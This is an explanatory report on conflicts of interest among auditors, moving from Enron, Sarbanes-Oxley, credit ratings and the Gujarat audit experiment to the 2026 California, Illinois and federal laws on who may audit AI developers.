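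Carter's proposal was practical because accounting firms already had the large staff of auditors that the government would have had to recruit. Many large companies were also buying audits voluntarily, because lenders and shareholders trusted audited accounts more. The main argument for letting companies pay is that an audit is worth buying only if outsiders trust the auditor, which gives accounting firms good reason to protect their reputations. This argument is weaker when the law requires audits, because a company may then simply want the cheapest audit the law accepts.

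### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had a valuable reputation to protect. It audited Enron, a Texas energy company that kept debts off its books through partnerships, some of them run by its own chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. For 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25m for the audit and $27m for consulting and other services.

Andersen knew Enron was a risky client. At a meeting in February 2001, according to Fox News (2015), Andersen staff discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and how much he earned from a partnership while managing Enron's finances. They estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100m a year and concluded that Andersen could manage the risks. In August, the Enron whistle-blower Sherron Watkins told Andersen she had serious concerns about the off-the-books deals, but the firm kept Enron as a client.

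On 16 October 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618m and told analysts that it would reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2bn. It filed for bankruptcy in December. Andersen employees had meanwhile destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* recounts that the firm gave up its American licences and its competitors bought most of its practices. Little of the firm remained by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction.

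Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, denied that the fees had made the firm less vigilant. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported his denial but described the $100m, which was a forecast, as consulting fees that Enron was already paying. Berardino had a point about the firm as a whole. Enron's $52m was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9bn, and no sensible firm would knowingly risk everything for that. But the partners who served Enron from Houston made many of the decisions and had far more to lose if the client left, and a firm's concern for its reputation works as a safeguard only if the people signing the accounts share it.

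The Congressional Research Service (2002), which advises American legislators, singled out Andersen's extensive consulting for Enron as a possible threat to the auditor's independence. The consulting drew most of the criticism, but Andersen also had to keep Enron as a client to earn its $25m audit fee. Under a ban on consulting, Andersen would still have received almost half of what Enron paid it and had the same reason to avoid a dispute with the company.

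### What accountants lobbied for and against

The public knew the size of the two fees because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, had required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. The requirement came out of a dispute over consulting. In June 2000 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, proposed to stop auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited. Andersen, Deloitte and KPMG opposed the plan, as did the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main association. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, also wrote to Levitt to object. The accountants argued that consulting helped auditors understand a client's business and that nobody had shown that it made audits worse. In November the SEC settled for narrower limits and the disclosure requirement.

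After Enron collapsed, the AICPA lobbied against the Senate's accounting bill and preferred a milder House bill. It might have succeeded, but in June 2002 WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen also audited, announced that it had treated $3.8bn of ordinary costs as investments. A month later Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which was close to the Senate's version.

Accountants had wanted the audit requirement and the freedom to sell other services, and had resisted outside control of their work. The Act extended the audit requirement, but it also restricted their sale of other services and put audit firms under an outside regulator.

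### The oversight board

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register audit firms, write auditing standards, inspect firms' work and punish misconduct. Until then, the profession had largely supervised itself by having firms review other firms. The board has five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of those two chairs the board, that person must not have practised during the five years before joining. Members may not share in an accounting firm's profits or receive payments from one, apart from fixed retirement payments. The SEC approves the board's rules and budget and can remove members for serious failures.

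These conditions let the board use accountants' knowledge without giving them a majority. The funding also keeps the board independent of individual companies. Each listed company pays a share of the budget based on its size:

*company's share = its average market value ÷ the total average market value of all the companies that pay.*

A company that makes up 1% of the total therefore pays 1% of the cost, whatever the board thinks of its auditor, and it can't choose to fund a different regulator instead. The board also doesn't profit from the fines it imposes, because the Act directs them to scholarships for accounting students. Congress could have paid auditors from a similar fund, but it left companies paying their own auditors.

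The PCAOB can also change with the government, because its members and budget depend on the SEC. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reports that the Trump administration gave the board new leadership in February 2026. In June the board proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. By August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. But in November it set up five specialist enforcement units to strengthen its investigations of misconduct, according to Prickett (2026) in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*.

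### Limits on consulting and on long relationships

Section 201 of the Act bars an audit firm from selling certain services to a company it audits. These include bookkeeping, design of financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, outsourced internal audits, management and personnel functions, investment banking, and legal services unrelated to the audit. Otherwise, a firm that had kept a company's books or designed its accounting system would be checking its own work. California's 2026 legislation on AI auditors borrows from these independence rules.

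The ban covers only a firm's audit clients, so the firm can still sell the same services to other companies. It can also do tax work for an audit client if the client's audit committee approves in advance. Another section requires this committee to consist of directors who are independent of management, and makes it responsible for hiring, paying and supervising the auditor. Under this rule, Enron's finance chief would have had less influence over the choice of auditor, but Enron would still have paid for the audit.

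Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires an audit's lead partner and reviewing partner to hand over to others after five years. A new partner may notice things the previous one had stopped questioning, and knows that a successor will eventually look at the same files. But the same firm can keep the audit, and a partner who loses the client still has to explain the loss to colleagues.

Rotating the whole firm would go further, because an auditor would know it was going to lose the client anyway. Accountants answer that a new firm needs time to learn a complicated business and is more likely to miss things in its first years. Congress only ordered a study of the idea, in section 207 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The PCAOB revived it in 2011 and dropped it after strong opposition from audit firms and companies. The European Union adopted firm rotation in 2014. Its rules generally require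 a change after ten years, with extensions if the company puts the audit out to tender or hires two firms jointly.

### A larger market for auditors

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave audit firms new work. Managers of listed companies must assess internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors and fraud in the accounts. Under section 404(b), the outside auditor must attest to that assessment. The Act does not allow this to be a separate engagement, so the work goes to the firm that already audits the accounts. A large accounting firm could also help companies it did not audit prepare to comply.

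Audit fees rose sharply when the requirement took effect in 2004, and companies complained so much that the PCAOB simplified its standard in 2007. Accountants had not written section 404 to enrich themselves. Their association, the AICPA, had opposed the Senate bill, though accountants liked this part of it. The AICPA's board had recommended reports of this kind in 1993, long before Enron's collapse.

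In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting more companies from auditor attestation. A company now counts as a "large accelerated filer" once the shares held by outside investors are worth $700m. Mondaq's *SEC proposes to simplify filer status for public companies* explains that the SEC would raise this threshold to $2bn, which a company would have to meet for two consecutive years, and exempt every company below it. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, calculated that about 27% of all listed companies would become exempt. The number still subject to attestation would fall by about 58%.

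Audit firms would lose business under the proposal. Their trade body, the Center for Audit Quality, supported simpler rules in its *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) but defended auditor attestation as an important part of the capital markets. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents companies that pay for audits, commended the proposal. Each position matches the commercial interests of the group that took it, so neither is good evidence about whether attestation is worth its cost.

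The objections from groups that don't sell audits carry more weight. NASAA opposed the exemptions, as did AFREF (2026), which campaigns for financial regulation. AFREF reminded the SEC that Congress introduced attestation to prevent frauds like Enron and WorldCom. NASBA (2026), which represents the state boards that license accountants, called the wider exemption its most significant concern, though its members are closer to the profession. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, supported simplification but objected that about 81% of the American companies analysed would have no attestation by default. The matter was still open in November, when SEC officials were holding meetings on it, according to the SEC's *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026).

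### Who pays for a bond rating

Enron's auditors missed its problems, and so did the three leading rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* notes that the agencies still rated Enron's debt as investment grade days before the bankruptcy. They made the same mistake with WorldCom and, in 2008, with the bank Lehman Brothers.

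A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. In 1936 federal bank regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds and told banks to use recognised rating manuals to identify them. After that, a bond's rating affected who could legally buy it, whether or not investors found the rating useful.

Brokers had to hold capital in case their investments lost value, and in 1975 the SEC let them hold less against highly rated bonds. To stop brokers from relying on an agency that gave everyone top marks, it counted only ratings from "nationally recognised statistical rating organisations". It accepted the three established agencies at once and admitted few others over the next 25 years. Rules for money market funds, insurers and pension funds also came to depend on ratings. The SEC had a sensible reason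 to screen agencies, but the result was close to the control over entry that Stigler described, because the rules created demand for ratings and the SEC approved very few sellers.

Rating agencies used to charge investors, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to share rating manuals without buying them. Charging issuers let the agencies publish ratings for free, but it also made them depend on payments from companies that wanted high ratings.

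*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to measure the effect by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the result, because Moody's was rating the same bonds under an unchanged payment model.

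The average rise in ratings was about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered the interest rate issuers paid, relative to safe debt, by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. Jiang and colleagues found the rise only where the conflict of interest was greater, which they identified by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

Higher ratings can still be accurate, and S&P's may have risen partly because it knew more. An issuer that hires an agency may give it confidential information, and a company with good private news gains most from doing so. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* found that optimistic issuer-paid ratings predicted higher future profits. After the change, issuer-paid agencies also predicted defaults more accurately and earlier, relative to investor-paid agencies.

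The two findings are compatible. Payment could bring an agency better information and also make it more generous in close cases, particularly for a valuable customer. Better information alone does not easily explain the pattern in the fees, unless the issuers that paid most also had the most to reveal. But the default evidence makes it hard to dismiss issuer-paid ratings as merely bought. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, goes further and says that the issuer-pays model consistently produces high-quality ratings. That is hard to accept after the 2008 financial crisis, when securities built from risky mortgages defaulted in large numbers despite top ratings. Moody's employees told the official inquiry that managers had put revenue and market share first once Moody's became a listed company, so the agency's ownership may have mattered as well as who paid it.

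Making investors pay for ratings would still leave some conflicts of interest. A fund that already owns a bond doesn't want it downgraded, and a fund that hopes to buy the bond cheaply might welcome a downgrade.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the crisis, mainly tried to reduce the demand that regulators had created for credit ratings. Congress told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules and find other ways to judge risk. It also required rating agencies to keep sales considerations out of rating decisions, gave the SEC more power to examine them, and made them publish more about their past accuracy. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security made from pooled loans. The final law called for a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the Senate's plan. Issuers still choose and pay most rating agencies, and many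 private investment contracts still require ratings.

### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. They tested such a reform with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

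The system already had many of the usual safeguards, but they did not work well. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, a stricter limit than the firm rotation that three former SEC chairmen recommended to Congress in 2002. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably took no measurements.

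The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a reformed system and left 240 under the old one during 2009 and 2010. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
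- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

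| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements found 59% of plants over it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time. They reported higher pollution at the plants under the reform, where the plant no longer chose or paid them and their work might be checked, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

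Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the overall reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limits. It used its toughest measures, such as cutting off electricity, in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% where the excess was less than half the limit. Honest reports gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them. The size of the average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the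 comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, though they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform caused the results, because every reformed plant got the whole package. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants. The parts also depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with a fixed fee and some repeat checks. Random assignment alone would not help an auditor whose fee was too low to pay for measurements, and without checks, an auditor paid a higher fee could secretly return the extra money to the plant. Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy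 had its own effect, since reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants just when the bonuses began. But that is a comparison over time, so another change could have caused the jump.

Repeat checks would be harder for company accounts than for factory emissions. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but no instrument gives the correct value of a complicated partnership. PCAOB inspectors review an auditor's files, which is a weaker check than repeating the audit. Financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in such markets. AI evaluations fall between the two, because a second evaluator can rerun a standard test but may disagree about what the result means. Anthropic's optional industry fund and random assignment match two parts of the Gujarat reform, but the experiment did not estimate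 how well those two would work without repeat checks.

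## California's 2026 laws on who may audit AI

In 2024, two years before California passed laws on who may audit AI, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to guard against critical harms and submit to outside audits, and it led to a dispute over a conflict of interest. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored it, which in California usually means they promoted the bill and helped draft it. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools.

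### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Hendrycks testified for the bill at a legislative hearing on 2 July 2024, two weeks before Gray Swan launched publicly. On 19 July Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication, argued that he could have a significant conflict of interest. It said the Center's lobbying arm had effectively written the bill, which would create a market for safety tools that Gray Swan was well placed to sell. It also warned that Gray Swan would gain enormous power over the industry if its tests became the accepted way to judge a model's safety.

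Nathan Calvin, who then worked for the lobbying arm, said on a podcast in May that it gave technical advice but that Wiener and his staff "made the final call". Hendrycks replied to his critics that the audits would be like those of the accounting firm PwC, in that an auditor would check whether a developer had done what it promised, but not whether its testing was good enough. He said that Gray Swan did not plan to offer these audits. Pirate Wires answered that such an auditor would need test results to examine, and that Shade, one of Gray Swan's first products, could supply them.

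Gray Swan could therefore have profited from the bill without auditing anyone, but probably not by much. SB 1047 would have covered only the largest models, whose developers can build many of their own tools. Gray Swan (2024) said on 25 July that it made products for developers of every size and that its business did not depend on the bill, on which it took no position. The company announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to him, valued the shares at about $20m.

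By the National Academies' definition, Hendrycks had a conflict of interest for as long as he owned the shares and spoke for the bill as a safety researcher, whatever his motives. Unless he told them, the legislators who heard him on 2 July were unlikely to know about the company, which had not yet launched. His divestment ended the financial conflict after the state Senate had approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, but before Wiener substantially amended it on 15 August and before the final votes, which the European Audiovisual Observatory dates to the end of that month. The divestment is good evidence that Hendrycks was sincere, since someone who backed the bill for profit would probably not have given up the shares while it was still moving through the legislature.

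Fortune (2024) reported that opponents of SB 1047, including the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, said it could stifle innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security".

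Over the next two years, legislators repeatedly added audit requirements to AI bills and then took them out. SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier developers, and a law on companion chatbots both passed only after legislators removed their audit requirements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of one of the later bills, quotes trade associations' complaint that AI auditing had no agreed standards or rules for auditors' conduct, which may explain the removals. In 2026, the legislature began by regulating the auditors.

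### A registry of AI auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates people and companies that assess AI on someone else's behalf. The final text, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

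A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. In 2025 the bill covered only audits that a state statute required. The final definition seems to include audits that companies buy voluntarily, for example to check that they are following the safety framework SB 53 makes them publish. METR's investigation at OpenAI would probably fall outside this definition, because the investigators examined what AI agents had done, not whether the company complied with California law.

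Registration is much easier to get than a licence. An auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, any certifications, a list of the laws it audits under, a short description of its services, and the procedures and standards it uses. It does not have to pass an exam or, unless the agency adds a rule, disclose who owns it, who invests in it or who buys its other services. A customer could therefore read an auditor's entry without learning that an AI developer owned the firm. The state must publish a warning that registration is not an endorsement.

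Members of the public can report an auditor for misconduct, and auditors may not stop their employees from doing so or punish them for it. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the state's Attorney General, though it must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. An auditor that loses its registration can no longer sell covered audits in California.

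### The test for conflicts of interest

AB 1405 bars auditors from accepting an audit if a financial stake, business tie, job or other interest could reasonably be expected to compromise their independence. Nobody has to prove that the interest changed the auditor's findings. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as a conflict, so a company can still choose and pay its own auditor.

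Auditors also may not evaluate their own work, a rule with the same purpose as Sarbanes-Oxley's limits on consulting. A firm that designed or ran a developer's testing system could not audit that system, but it could audit another developer's. The rule is less clear for a firm that sells standard testing software to many developers, as Gray Swan and Promptfoo do. The rule covers what the auditor materially designed, developed, implemented or operated "for the auditee", and the firm might argue that it built the software for customers in general. The general test could still disqualify the firm, because selling software to the company it audits is a business relationship.

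The bill passed without its strictest employment rule, a 12-month bar in both directions that was in the 2025 version. The Senate Judiciary Committee said the bar was meant to prevent collusion.

| | 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from the auditor to the audited company | No job with the company for 12 months after the audit | No seeking, negotiating or accepting a job while working on the audit |
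| Moving from the company to the auditor | No audit if the company had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months | For 12 months, no assignment to an audit of matters for which the person had material responsibility at the company |

There is a good argument for relaxing the rule on people who move from a company to an auditor. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for one of a few developers, and an audit firm needs to hire some of them. Under the final law, it can hire a developer's former head of safety testing immediately, provided she stays off audits of her own work for a year. It can assign a former salesman from the same developer to audits immediately.

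The change for auditors who move to developers is harder to defend. An auditor can sign a favourable report and ask the developer for a job days later. If she already hopes to work there, she has a reason to be lenient during the audit, and the ban on negotiating before it ends does little to prevent that. AI developers also pay far more than most auditors could, which makes the move more tempting.

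### Separate treatment for accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register like other auditors, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its rules on independence and audit report contents if they follow their own profession's standards. These include California's accountancy law and the code of conduct of their main association, the AICPA. The Government Operations Agency can refer complaints about accountants to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

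The exemption for accountants avoids making them follow two sets of rules on the same subject. The Board can also threaten an accountant's whole livelihood, while the AI registry controls only one line of work. But the AICPA also lobbies for accountants, and it fought stricter rules before and after Enron's collapse. The exemption could also become more valuable. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further independence standards for AI auditors, and as the exemption is worded, accountants who follow their professional code would automatically satisfy those too. If the agency restored the 12-month bar, the bar might bind a small AI testing company but not a large accounting firm.

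### Independent verification under SB 813

SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a scheme for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) begin with a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records. The first version about AI would have let private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. A later version weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut.

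This legal protection would have made certificates valuable even though they were voluntary. Developers worried about lawsuits would have paid well for a certificate and would have had a strong incentive to seek the most lenient certifier. Legislators removed the protection. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the state is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

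The version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2026 would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The commission would have written minimum standards for checking that an AI system complied with the law, and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it. The final law dropped the commission and both levels of standards. It instead gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which must convene working groups and report their findings to the legislature.

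By 1 January 2028 the agency must decide how organisations apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and how they can lose the designation. The Next Web reported that the state must certify IVOs by then, but the deadline in the text is for the rules, so the first designations could come later. The agency must consider whether an applicant has the necessary expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO can accept a market-rate fee from a company it assesses, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out the most direct financial pressure, but it would not have helped much with Arthur Andersen, which stood to lose a valuable client even though its fee did not depend on its verdict.

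Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported an earlier version of SB 813, argued that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect. That is a strong reason to leave methods to specialists, but letting applicants propose them also allows a company that sells tests to suggest its own as the measure of safety. The agency will need enough expertise to recognise a weak proposal.

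SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 doesn't compel companies to buy audits either, so the two laws create little immediate demand. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that they were a first step towards a system with more "required or expected audits". The legislature had also passed SB 1119, which would require independent audits of companion chatbots used by children.

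The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may notice when one of them proposes a criterion that suits only itself, but they are less likely to object to criteria that are too easy for all of them, since any of them might be assessed. The agency must also consult AI auditors as appropriate, who may prefer criteria that they meet and newcomers do not. SB 813 does not itself require any of these advisers to disclose what they sell or own. The conflict rules in both laws apply only to the auditors, whereas Hendrycks's conflict arose from helping to shape a rule while owning shares in a company that might profit from it.

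### Who asked for what

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of IVOs, sponsored SB 813. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. Its staff and donors would gain influence if governments adopted its model, but that interest is much weaker than that of a company expecting audit fees.

Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, was one of ten organisations on the July list of registered supporters. It could win customers if state designation increased demand for audits. Most of the others, such as Children Now and Mothers Against Media Addiction, had nothing obvious to sell. Some groups that don't sell audits still promoted the new market as a benefit. TechEquity Action, which supported AB 1405, told senators that the bill would create "a new professional sector of AI auditors" and high-quality jobs.

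Accountants benefited particularly from the wording. In July, McNerney agreed to reserve a commission seat for a practising accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession". It replaced a seat for the president of the Board of Accountancy, which regulates the profession. Other amendments told the commission to consider accountancy bodies' standards. The commission was later dropped, but accountants gained from a late change to SB 813's definition of an audit. The definition had referred to checking whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security, which might mean testing the system. The final version, like the definition in AB 1405, refers to internal controls, which accountants routinely examine. Hendrycks had compared SB 1047's audits to those done by PwC, an accounting firm that the new definition suits.

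That pattern suggests, but does not prove, that accountants obtained the changes. The committee attributed the July amendments only to "stakeholder feedback", and no accounting association appeared on its list of supporters and opponents. AI companies may have wanted the same changes. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations had asked that AI auditors be certified professionals who faced legal consequences for misconduct. Accountants already met both conditions. Legislators could also have concluded on their own that a profession with its own regulator did not need a second one.

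The evidence of influence is much stronger for a smaller change. Encode, an advocacy group, asked that the legislature appoint some of the commission's members so that the governor would not control it. The committee's analysis quotes the request and records that McNerney agreed to give the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each "in response to this concern".

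OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the two bills, according to MLex (2026). Lehane announced OpenAI's support on 9 September, the day Newsom signed them. The legislature had already approved the final text, so the announcement cannot have changed the wording, although OpenAI may have lobbied privately before then. The laws suit large developers reasonably well because they help build a supply of auditors, which the companies will need if Congress makes audits compulsory, without requiring any audits in the meantime.

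Trade associations opposed the bills throughout. The California Chamber of Commerce said no seven people could know enough to set standards for every use of AI. The committee suggested working groups as one remedy, and the final law has them instead of a commission. The Chamber may have caused that change, but legislators could have dropped the commission for other reasons, such as cost. TechNet objected that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing different schemes, so companies might face conflicting requirements. In 2025, TechNet and other associations had also called AB 1405's whistleblower protections unnecessary, but the final law includes them.

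BSA, a software industry association, argued in 2025 that AI auditing was too immature to be mandatory because it lacked agreed standards and rules for auditors' conduct. AB 1405 would have supplied some of those rules, yet BSA opposed it. In September 2026, BSA said California should build on national and international standards instead of creating its own regime. That position is consistent if BSA expects those standards soon. It also benefits BSA's members, who would avoid paying for audits until then.

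### The Illinois law and the federal bills

Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires frontier developers with more than $500m in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. MLex reports that it was the first state law to require third-party audits of these companies and that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the bill, the auditor's report must list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have, and explain how the auditor manages such conflicts. Illinois has therefore created demand for AI audits, but it relies largely on disclosure to keep the auditors independent. California has more detailed rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire one.

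In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs and required every large frontier developer to retain one. They then included the idea in the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's office announced the bill's introduction on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

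The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) judge whether the very largest developers' safeguards were adequate. Hendrycks said SB 1047's auditors would not make that judgment. Other large developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks, and the auditor would not need a licence. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

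To get a licence, an IVO would have to show its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry". This is stricter than California's requirement of independence from the company under assessment, and would probably exclude a testing company owned by another AI developer. It is also awkward to apply because IVOs would earn their fees from AI developers, so the Commerce Department would have to decide how much of that income an IVO could receive and still count as independent. Congress's audit office would report every year on the market for IVOs and on threats to their independence.

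The bill would also limit lawsuits against IVOs. If a model an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one claim could bankrupt them. But the threat of being sued also gives IVOs a reason to be careful. The main penalty left would be losing the licence. The government would have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom praised this rule because it ties a verifier's licence to results.

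If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would override state laws that place new obligations on developers concerning third-party audits of frontier risks. That would likely include the Illinois audit requirement. California's two laws might be less affected, since most of their obligations fall on auditors.

### The auditors' own proposal

People who work on AI auditing have proposed stricter conditions than any of these governments has. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) called for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for waiting periods when people move between AI companies and audit firms. They also wanted standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

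| Proposed condition | California's two laws | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of financial relationships | IVOs report relevant changes in funding every year; no general rule for other auditors | Audit report lists conflicts of the staff involved | IVOs report funding and revenue sources; compliance audits list staff conflicts |
| Limits on shopping for an auditor | Company chooses its auditor | Company chooses its auditor | Company chooses its auditor, but the government can order an extra assessment |
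| Waiting periods | 12 months for some people moving from the company to the auditor; none in the other direction | None in the committee's summary | Left to regulations |
| Less dependence on the audited company's fees | Company may pay | Company hires the auditor | Company may pay |

California comes closest on waiting periods, and the 2025 version of AB 1405 would have met that condition more fully. None of the three governments has changed who chooses and pays the auditor, although in June Anthropic had suggested paying auditors from a common industry fund and assigning them at random. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which is a version of the repeat checks used in Gujarat. But repeat measurements in Gujarat were routine, and auditors knew that any reading might be checked. An IVO would worry less about checks that the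 government orders only when it sees fit.

Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which assess AI systems or other products, and of a company that insures AI. All of these organizations could get more business if audits became common. Another co-author is from Fathom. But several of their conditions would burden auditors, who would have to disclose their finances and give up some job offers. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke accreditation. California's agency can remove an auditor from its registry after a complaint, but a lenient audit that pleased the developer might never prompt one, and AB 1405 does not require the agency to inspect auditors' work routinely, as the PCAOB does.

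## OpenAI's campaign for age checks and Sam Altman's identity company

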